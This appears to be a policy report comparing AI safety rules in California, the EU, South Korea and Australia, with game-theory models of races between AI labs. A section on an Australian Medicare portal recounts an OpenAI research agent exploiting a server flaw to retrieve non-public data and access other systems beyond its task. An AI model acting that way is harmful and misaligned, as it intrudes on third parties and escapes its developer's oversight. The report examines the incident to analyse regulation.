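California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases the risk. An AI system can therefore break into another company without its developer having to tell the state. Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

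In August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. But Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

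GovAI points out that the public learned of this and similar incidents only because AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers chose to disclose them. It recommends requiring developers to report near misses, including those during training and testing, and having independent investigators examine the serious ones. The EU rules do not require outside investigations, nor do they require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another. GovAI also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Without it, a wider duty to report could encourage companies to look less hard for their failures.

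### Does publication change conduct?

SB 53 makes a developer's published promises enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to having outside experts test any model that might help to make biological weapons, and it skips the test, the attorney general could sue it for breaking its own framework without having to prove that the model was dangerous. A company that broke the same promise made in a Hiroshima report would risk only embarrassment.

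But companies write their own frameworks, and a law that penalizes them for breaking commitments gives them a reason to commit to little. Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any specific test. A company can also rewrite an inconvenient commitment, provided it publishes and explains the change. Publicity may discourage the worst changes, but it does little to restrain a company whose competitors are weakening their frameworks too.

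In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks. CSIS cites a tracker that later gave Anthropic a B– for keeping these promises and the other leading companies a C or worse. It also cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as AI helping terrorists with biological or cyber attacks. These are critics' judgements, but they suggest that signing a public commitment did not by itself make companies act on it.

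The state laws may also have changed little at first because the bills that passed, CSIS found, were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did. For a company that already had a safety framework, the main effect of such a law is to make the framework harder to abandon. That could still be valuable if competition pushes companies to cut safety work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends mandatory transparency partly on these grounds, arguing that it suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

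Disclosure can also be useful without changing what developers do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people unprotected if they wait. The law leaves companies to design their own safety practices, but it lets the state collect evidence of how well these work and gives officials ways to check that evidence. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. Without these means of verification, the state would mainly be collecting companies' accounts of themselves.

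Nobody can yet measure how the Hiroshima reports affect organisations' conduct. The OECD changed the questions between 2025 and 2026 and invited many new organisations, so a difference between the two sets of answers need not mean that anyone changed their practices. A better test would be to follow the same organisations through several rounds of version 2.0 and check a sample of their answers. Until then, the reports are best read as descriptions of organisations' practices. The EU and California have stronger means of changing what companies do, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

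### Trade secrets and fragmented rules

Developers' oldest objection to disclosure is that it gives away trade secrets. For example, a rival could use a detailed list of training data to learn which sources were worth buying. All three schemes allow for this concern. The OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential information, and the EU requires only a summary of training content. Under SB 53, a company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it has removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

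Letting companies redact trade secrets answers most of the objection to public disclosure, but companies can abuse it because they initially decide what counts as a secret. A regulator that can demand the full text is a better safeguard than a rule against excessive redaction, since outsiders cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained a valuable method or an embarrassing test result. The EU's AI Office has that power. The trade secrets argument is much weaker against confidential disclosure to officials, although companies may reasonably worry about leaks.

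Companies also object to facing several sets of rules. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, writing in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, calls fragmentation "the real threat" and argues that differing definitions of risk and transparency make compliance harder. She presents the Hiroshima framework as a common language. The OECD published the post on its site and Salesforce helped develop version 2.0 of the framework, so neither is a neutral judge of it.

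A common questionnaire can remove some of the work of gathering evidence. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU rules in June 2026. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, it found that 80% of the questions dealt with matters the EU also regulates, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, were strongly or partly aligned with the EU's requirements. A company could reuse much of its paperwork, but a Hiroshima report would not show that it had complied with EU law, and the OECD does not claim that it would.

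American states have done more to avoid fragmentation than the companies' complaint implies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that New York deliberately aligned the RAISE Act with SB 53. Where the two laws still differ, a company can often satisfy both by following the stricter rule, for instance by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Differences in scope between the EU and the United States are harder to reconcile. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, while the state laws cover only catastrophes, so a developer selling in both markets must assess some risks under EU rules that no American state requires it to assess.

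### The date and match tests

The OECD launched the Hiroshima framework three months after it published the 2024 report, but the G7 had requested the framework well before. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) is dated 15 October 2024, a month before the report came out. The EU AI Act is older still, and it had already provided for the code of practice that followed in 2025. None of these measures began with the expert group's list, although the 2026 version of the Hiroshima framework is recent enough that the list could have influenced it.

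SB 53 passes the date test, as do the New York and Illinois laws. However, a US state is not a member government, and California had its own reasons to act. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047.

The EU's rules match the priority best, even in its firmer wording, because they require disclosure and let regulators check it. They bind developers who sell in the 22 OECD countries in the EU. The Hiroshima framework matches only the softer wording, since the G7 governments promote disclosure without requiring it. SB 53 would meet the firmer wording for the largest models if it were a national law.

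The US government has kept its arrangements voluntary. An order in June 2026 set up a framework for companies willing to give officials access to their models before release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These arrangements promote disclosure to officials but give the public no right to see the results. President Trump has opposed state regulation of AI and in December 2025 ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws in court. If the task force succeeded against SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, the United States would lose most of its safety disclosure requirements for frontier developers.

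## Risk management duties in South Korea and the EU

The OECD's fourth priority, risk management, aims to reduce the dangers that disclosure lets outsiders see. South Korea made risk management a legal duty for some AI systems in January 2026, but it is generally not issuing fines for at least a year. The EU legislated earlier, but in July 2026 it postponed its main duties until December 2027 and August 2028.

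### Managing the risks of a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software for scoring job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. Managing the software's risks takes six steps, and the two firms repeat most of them for as long as the software is in use.

1. Identify. The vendor lists what could go wrong, including through misuse it can foresee. The software might mark women down because the chain mostly hired men in the past, or a busy manager might reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications.
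2. Assess. The vendor estimates how likely and how serious each harm is. Say tests show that the software wrongly rejects 2% of qualified men and 6% of qualified women. If 10,000 qualified men and 10,000 qualified women apply each year, 200 men and 600 women lose an interview they deserved.
3. Treat. The vendor might retrain the software to ignore career breaks and advise the chain to have someone read a sample of the rejected applications. It then tests again and decides whether the remaining errors are acceptable.
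4. Monitor. Both firms check the results in real use. If applicants start writing their applications with chatbots, last year's tests may no longer show how well the software works.
5. Report. The chain tells the vendor about any problem, and the vendor warns its other customers and, where the law requires it, a regulator.
6. Withdraw. If the vendor cannot fix the problem, it switches the software off or takes it off the market.

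Neither firm can do all of this alone, because the vendor knows how the software works and the chain sees what happens to applicants. A law that binds only one of them doesn't cover the work that only the other can do.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, divides the act's duties into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields.

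Littler's *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law* explains that high-impact systems are those that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, in fields including healthcare, nuclear safety, lending and hiring. A company that offers such a system must carry out a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, have people supervise the system, and document these measures. It must also make an effort to assess the effects on fundamental rights in advance, but the assessment itself is not mandatory.

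These duties fall on "AI business operators", which develop AI or offer products and services that use it. The vendor of the hiring software is clearly an operator. The supermarket chain may count as a user instead, because it uses the software only for its own recruitment. If so, the act places few duties on the chain, even though it decides who gets an interview.

In South Korea, developers of frontier models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, the same as California's, so very few models can qualify. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described these duties as a world first. South Korea may be the first country to have them, but the EU's duties for models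 with systemic risk took effect earlier, in August 2025.

Foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea if they meet any of three thresholds, which Littler lists as global annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $681 million), sales in South Korea of 10 billion won, and a million daily users in the country.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection among the violations that draw fines. Poor risk management is not itself a finable violation, so the ministry must first order the company to improve and can fine it only if it disobeys. For a large developer, the order and the publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

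The ministry is also deferring most investigations during the grace period, which will last at least a year. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says there are exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The ministry has opened a help desk and issued guidelines on topics such as how to decide whether a system is high-impact. It appears not to have imposed any fines so far.

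Companies needed the advice. Start-ups complained that the act's language was vague, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026), and ZwillGen also found that the act gives little detail on the scope of its obligations. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* raises doubts about whether the law can keep up with the technology. A grace period is a reasonable response to vague rules if the ministry uses it to clarify them.

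### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk and covers the six steps in more detail than the Korean act. The vendor would have to consider foreseeable misuse, test the software against metrics chosen beforehand, and build in automatic record-keeping. After the sale, the vendor would have to monitor the software's performance and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. If the software broke the rules, the vendor would have to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

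The supermarket chain would have to follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people in charge of overseeing the software, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it was using the system. If it had reason to think the software was dangerous, it would have to stop using it and alert the vendor and the authorities.

The EU's rules are weakest on verification. Vendors of hiring software assess their own compliance, with no outside inspector. Public bodies must assess the software's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but private employers generally don't have to. Regulators can later inspect a vendor's documents and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These fines give large companies a far stronger reason to comply than South Korea's do.

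### The postponement

Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force. It moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes its late publication, on 24 July.

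The Omnibus was meant to simplify the Act and fix acknowledged problems in implementing it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The industry federation FEDIL says the delay is meant to allow time to put technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement begins. The standards matter because the Act uses general terms such as "appropriate" accuracy. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the vendor of the hiring software would have to guess what error rate a regulator would accept.

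This is a good reason for some delay, but it was largely the EU's own institutions, standards bodies and member states that were not ready. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Companies that had prepared on time gained nothing for an expense that their competitors avoided by waiting.

Foxxe Labs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* describes the prospect of delay as 16 more months of "lighter-touch regulation" and notes that civil society organisations had raised concerns. The effect will last much longer for some systems, because the duties generally do not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the deadline unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that releases hiring software in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could sell it to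 private employers for years without meeting the duties.

Job applicants still have some protection. EU discrimination law applies whether or not an employer uses AI, and the GDPR restricts important decisions made entirely by machines. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause in regulation. But discrimination law mostly helps people after they have been harmed, and only if they discover the discrimination. A vendor required to test its software might find out before anyone applied that it wrongly rejects three times as many women as men, which a rejected applicant rarely learns.

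### The OECD's voluntary guidance

While these duties wait, companies have a voluntary alternative. The OECD (2026) gives six steps of its own in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which two of its committees approved on 26 January 2026. Due diligence here means looking for the harm a business may cause or be connected with, and dealing with it. A company should:

1. build responsible conduct into its policies and management
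2. identify and assess actual and potential harm
3. stop, prevent or reduce it
4. track the results
5. communicate what it has done
6. provide or co-operate in a remedy where appropriate

The guidance covers more of the supply chain than either law, addressing suppliers of data, computing power and funding as well as developers and users of AI. Both an investor in the hiring software company and the firm that labelled its training data would be expected to look into discrimination.

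The OECD says existing frameworks for managing AI risks deal less fully with remedies, the last step, and with consulting the people affected. If the hiring software had wrongly rejected 400 more women than men, retraining it would help future applicants, but a remedy for the women already rejected might be a fresh review of their applications.

*The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the organisation's AI blog, describes the guidance as "internationally agreed" and "government-backed". That gives the guidance more standing than the 2024 report, but companies can still ignore it. The guidance is linked to a complaints procedure because it helps companies follow the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Governments that sign up to those guidelines must maintain offices that hear complaints about companies and offer mediation, though the offices cannot order compensation.

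OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* expresses disappointment that the OECD's guidance does not identify AI's many human and environmental risks. The network of civil society groups, which had lobbied for stronger wording for two years, still considers the guidance useful. It offers plenty of practical examples to companies that want to manage their risks, but companies that do not want to will face no penalty.

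### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then found a way to make the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, and it retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or other personal information.

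OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) adds that the agent had accessed three other systems.

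The case is a useful test of risk management because failures occurred at several steps. The risk should have been identifiable, since an agent with internet access and a research task may well look for data it is not supposed to have. An obvious treatment would have been to limit the websites it could reach or what it could send to them. Monitoring was the most serious failure, because 54 days passed between the breach and the date by which OpenAI had documented it.

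The EU's high-risk duties would probably not have applied to a similar breach in Europe, even without the postponement. They cover systems for listed uses and regulated products, and an experimental agent reading about health spending falls into neither category. The rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk come closer to applying, and they include a duty to report serious incidents. But the Act defines these mainly by their results, such as injury, major disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of fundamental rights, and this breach may not have been harmful enough to qualify.

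As written, South Korea's duties for frontier models fit the case better. If the model was above the threshold, its developer would have needed a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It is less clear whether the duties cover a model used only inside the company. The act also requires developers to submit results to the ministry, which is different from promptly warning the owner of a hacked website.

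A reporting deadline would have been of limited help. If OpenAI had had 15 days from 12 August, it would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident can't shorten the weeks before it notices. To shorten those, a law would have to require companies to monitor agents while they are running. The government also needed a better way to receive the warning than an inbox that staff checked once a day.

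### Australia's response

Australia had no general AI law at the time. The industry department's *Keep Australians safe*, part of the government's earlier plan, left existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute. An OpenAI bot's breach of a health system quickly prompted a change, and by late September the government was considering mandatory reporting under laws that would start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

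On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government said it would consider making AI companies:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- publish safety and security frameworks
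- keep up with new standards as the technology changes

ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that these standards would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. The vendor of an ordinary hiring tool would therefore be unaffected. The first duty is central to the Medicare case because it covers development, when a model may have fewer safeguards than the public version.

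The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Their wording is more cautious than the prime minister's. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another is to explore legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. A third suggests a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply to companies that develop a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to stop the harm. A company's best defence against that charge would be careful risk management.

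It is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for it. The company apologised in September for the breach and for its slow response. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the leaders of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but said that a similar incident elsewhere could be worse.

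*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents. The same question applies in Europe, where one reason for the postponement was that authorities were not ready.

### When nobody can estimate the risk

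The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition works well for hiring software, because the vendor can count wrong rejections over thousands of applications, but much less well for an agent that does something new, because there are no past cases to count.

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) argues that AI risks are hard to estimate because there is little historical evidence, models change quickly, and their behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict what they do after release. We may know that a model can help with a cyberattack without knowing how many more attacks there will be or how much damage they will do.

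Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a major breach by an AI agent in a given year is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and that the damage would be between $10 million and $10 billion. The expected loss, which is probability times damage, is then between $10,000 and $1 billion a year. That range is too wide to be much help to an official deciding whether to require a safeguard that costs $5 million a year.

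A government that chooses to wait for better evidence may get it too late. Régis and colleagues instead recommend resilience, drawing on a guide for policymakers produced with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Governments would reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and stay able to change course as they learn more. For the Medicare portal, this could have meant fixing the flaw in the public interface, keeping non-public files off that server, and staffing a channel for urgent warnings. All three measures would have been worthwhile however likely an attack was, and they would also have helped against human hackers.

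Relying on resilience moves much of the work from the companies that create a risk to the people and agencies exposed to it. Services Australia did not choose to have an OpenAI agent on its server, and it seems unfair to leave the taxpayer with the whole bill for stronger defences. Officials also still need a rough idea of which attacks are most likely and most damaging, because no government can fix every weakness. Some harms, such as a pandemic started with an engineered virus, could be so great that recovering afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention.

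Resilience therefore makes more sense as an addition to developers' duties than as a replacement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats risk management as a useful framework, despite the difficulties of applying it to the most advanced models. Some duties do not depend on precise risk estimates. A developer can restrict an agent's internet access and monitor its activity without knowing the probability of a breach, much as a laboratory locks up dangerous chemicals without calculating the chance of theft.

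### How the measures compare with the priority

The EU's high-risk duties, like the rest of the original AI Act, predate the report. They match the priority closely because they cover an AI system's whole lifecycle and bind both the vendor and the user. But they do not apply yet, and the EU's main decision on the subject since the report appeared has been to delay them.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI act less than seven weeks after the OECD published the report. Legislators had been working on AI bills for years, so the report is unlikely to have shaped the text. It could have had more influence on the detailed decrees, which took effect in January 2026. South Korea is the clearest example of a member government doing what the expert group recommended under this priority. Its act requires risk management for high-impact systems and frontier models, but small fines and a long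 grace period weaken it in practice.

The OECD's due diligence guidance also came after the report, but it is advice to companies, not a government measure. According to its foreword, the work stems from an instruction ministers gave in May 2024, six months before the report.

Australia's plans would meet the priority for frontier developers if parliament passed them, but would leave out most other high-risk systems. The Medicare breach is an obvious cause of the plans. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, and until then Australian law contains no general duty to manage the risks of AI.

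## Attempts to restrain competitive races and concentrated power

A developer that takes the time to test a model thoroughly may lose customers to one that does not. The OECD's fifth priority, mitigating competitive races, is meant to relieve that pressure, chiefly through safety standards that governments agree on together. Its ninth, mitigating excessive concentration of power, addresses the danger that a few developers become so dominant that nobody can restrain them. Governments have mostly responded to races with voluntary promises. They also face a trade-off, because having fewer competitors may slow a race but leaves more power with those that remain.

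### A race between two developers

Suppose two companies, North and South, are about to release rival AI models into a market worth $10 billion in profits. Each can test its model fully or cut the tests short. If both make the same choice, they split the profits equally. If only one cuts its tests short, it releases first and takes 80%. But each company that cuts its tests short creates a separate 20% chance of a disaster that would wipe out both companies' profits. The table shows what each can expect to earn, in billions of dollars.

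| | South tests fully | South cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| North tests fully | North 5.0, South 5.0 | North 1.6, South 6.4 |
| North cuts tests | North 6.4, South 1.6 | North 3.2, South 3.2 |

If North alone cuts its tests, it has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster and getting $8 billion, for an expected value of $6.4 billion. If both cut their tests, the chance that neither causes a disaster is only 64%, and each can expect $3.2 billion.

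North earns more by cutting its tests whatever South does: $6.4 billion instead of $5 billion if South tests, and $3.2 billion instead of $1.6 billion if South cuts. South is in the same position, so both cut their tests and expect $3.2 billion each, although both would prefer the $5 billion each could have had if both had tested. Exchanging promises would not help, since each would gain by breaking its own. A regulator could solve the problem with a penalty of more than $1.6 billion for cutting tests, if the companies were sure they would be caught.

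The problem changes if cutting tests is more dangerous. With a 40% chance of disaster, a company that cuts alone can expect only $4.8 billion, so it prefers to test as long as its rival does too. But if South cuts, North can expect $1.2 billion by testing and $1.8 billion by cutting. Neither company now wants to cheat as long as it is confident that the other won't.

Some AI company leaders describe their situation in this second way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what would let two such firms stop.

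In their model, each firm keeps advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop before the technology passes a certain level. If they find out slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster, even if both would have been willing to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection may not help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

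In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, a race could also become more dangerous when competitors knew one another's capabilities, because those that were nearly level would cut safety to get ahead. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager found that this result depends on the assumption that a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. When luck plays a larger part, openness is often safer, because firms that learn they are far apart compete less. Disclosure, an OECD priority, could therefore calm a race or intensify it. Publishing safety tests seems less likely to intensify a race than publishing how close a company is to its next breakthrough.

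### What happens when more companies compete

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, extend the analysis to many firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. The model assumes that coming first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

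When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of the study for general readers, suggests this may explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and call for regulation while spending billions on the technology.

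Limiting resources such as computing power does not always make the race safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they can also reduce the danger when there are few firms, because each firm can do more safety work. The result that more firms mean more danger depends on the industry's total resources staying fixed, but in practice a new company often brings new investment.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a binding rule might achieve. The model follows three labs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule limiting the share of computing power that each lab spends on making models more capable, it takes 69 months, and the chance falls to about 6%. If the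 initial chance is 25%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%.

The 18 months and the 75% are judgements that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast outcomes. The main version of the rule would nearly stop capability research, cutting its share of labs' computing power from 50% to 0.06%. A milder rule that added only 12 months would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. Gan's calculation also leaves out what the public would lose by waiting longer for new medicines or other benefits.

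Gan gives two reasons why the labs go so fast. Each wants to win the market, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. If every lab bore the full danger but still competed for the market, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to roughly a third. Liability law is also meant to make companies bear the risks they create, but no company could pay for a catastrophe on this scale, and there might be no survivors to sue.

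The models differ on how much one cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm convincingly commits to safety, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, when one lab nearly halts, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. That achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

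They also differ on whether progress in safety research slows a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, and finds that faster progress on safety makes it easier for them to hold back together. In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by racing harder, which cancels a quarter to a third of the benefit, but the research still reduces the overall risk.

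Experiments with people suggest that the company in second place may need more watching than the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and it attributes unsafe choices to falling behind. In a similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps and a safe choice moves it one step. After nine rounds on average, the company may lose everything because of the risks it took. Only the company that took the risks bears these losses, so the game includes the pressure to keep up but not the danger to everyone else.

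### Fewer rivals or less concentrated power

If one company owned both North and South, it would have no rival to beat, so it could test both models fully and still collect the whole $10 billion. Merging the competitors would end the race, but it would also create the kind of dominant company that the OECD's ninth priority is meant to prevent. Such a company could charge more and ignore its critics.

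Co-operation between separate companies raises a milder version of the problem. Agreements between rivals to hold back a product are suspect under competition law because they usually harm customers. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from a University of Pennsylvania policy centre, uses the term "AI cartel" for one proposed form of governance, which would separate military from civilian uses. Gan would treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. The distinction is sensible in principle, but a deal to delay a more capable model also protects the sales of existing ones.

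Openness is one of two other approaches that might serve both priorities. In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Openness would also spread power, which is why the OECD recommends publicly available technology. But real companies publish late and keep some research to themselves, and anyone can misuse an open model. Some nudification sites, for example, run on a downloadable one.

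The other approach is a publicly funded developer that puts safety ahead of speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that its entry could make private firms more cautious, even though it adds a competitor. Switzerland is advancing a similar approach, according to the University of Chicago's account. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model with documented training data. Apertus gives researchers and companies an alternative to commercial models, but it is well behind the most advanced ones, so it is unlikely to affect how fast the leading developers move.

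### Italy's order to Meta

Competition authorities have so far done more about access to customers than about the number of companies that can train advanced models. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from January 2026. Meta's own assistant would have been the only one left in the app. In December the Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while it investigated whether the company was abusing a dominant position.

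In response to the order, Meta exempted Italian phone numbers from the exclusion, which kept rival chatbots available to Italian WhatsApp users. Meta later began charging chatbot companies for the messages they sent in Italy. The order did not address the OECD's main example of concentration, the small number of companies that control the computing power for training advanced models.

An order like this probably does little to speed up the race between those companies, because it affects how people reach a chatbot without changing how many labs build the models behind it. The two priorities conflict most when a government breaks up or subsidises the labs themselves.

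### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments' main joint attempt to restrain the race was a series of AI summits. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, a year before the OECD published its list. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks together and to meet again, but the declaration did not limit what any developer could do. They kept both promises, and Yoshua Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety.

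The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to what the OECD later recommended. Governments pledged to identify unacceptable levels of risk, a pledge that could have become a common standard. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set themselves. If every competitor had adopted strict limits and kept to them, none could have gained by cutting safety work. China took part but did not sign the governments' pledge, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' commitments.

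Governments were supposed to make progress on these risk levels before the next summit, in Paris, but agreed on none. Most leading companies did publish safety frameworks, though critics rated them poorly. But each company set its own limits, so one with strict limits could still lose business to a rival with looser ones.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, safety competed for attention with jobs, energy and investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. About 60 signatories, including China, supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement called for avoiding market concentration, the subject of the OECD's ninth priority, but contained no agreed levels of risk.

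The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement. Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could damage the AI industry. The British government, by contrast, complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The statement largely avoided the gravest dangers of AI, which Britain had started the summits to discuss.

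More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. It was easy to sign because it relied on voluntary initiatives. Over successive summits, the number of signatories had grown while the texts required less on safety. In New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, gave an opening address on responsible AI governance, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann*.

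### The White House accord

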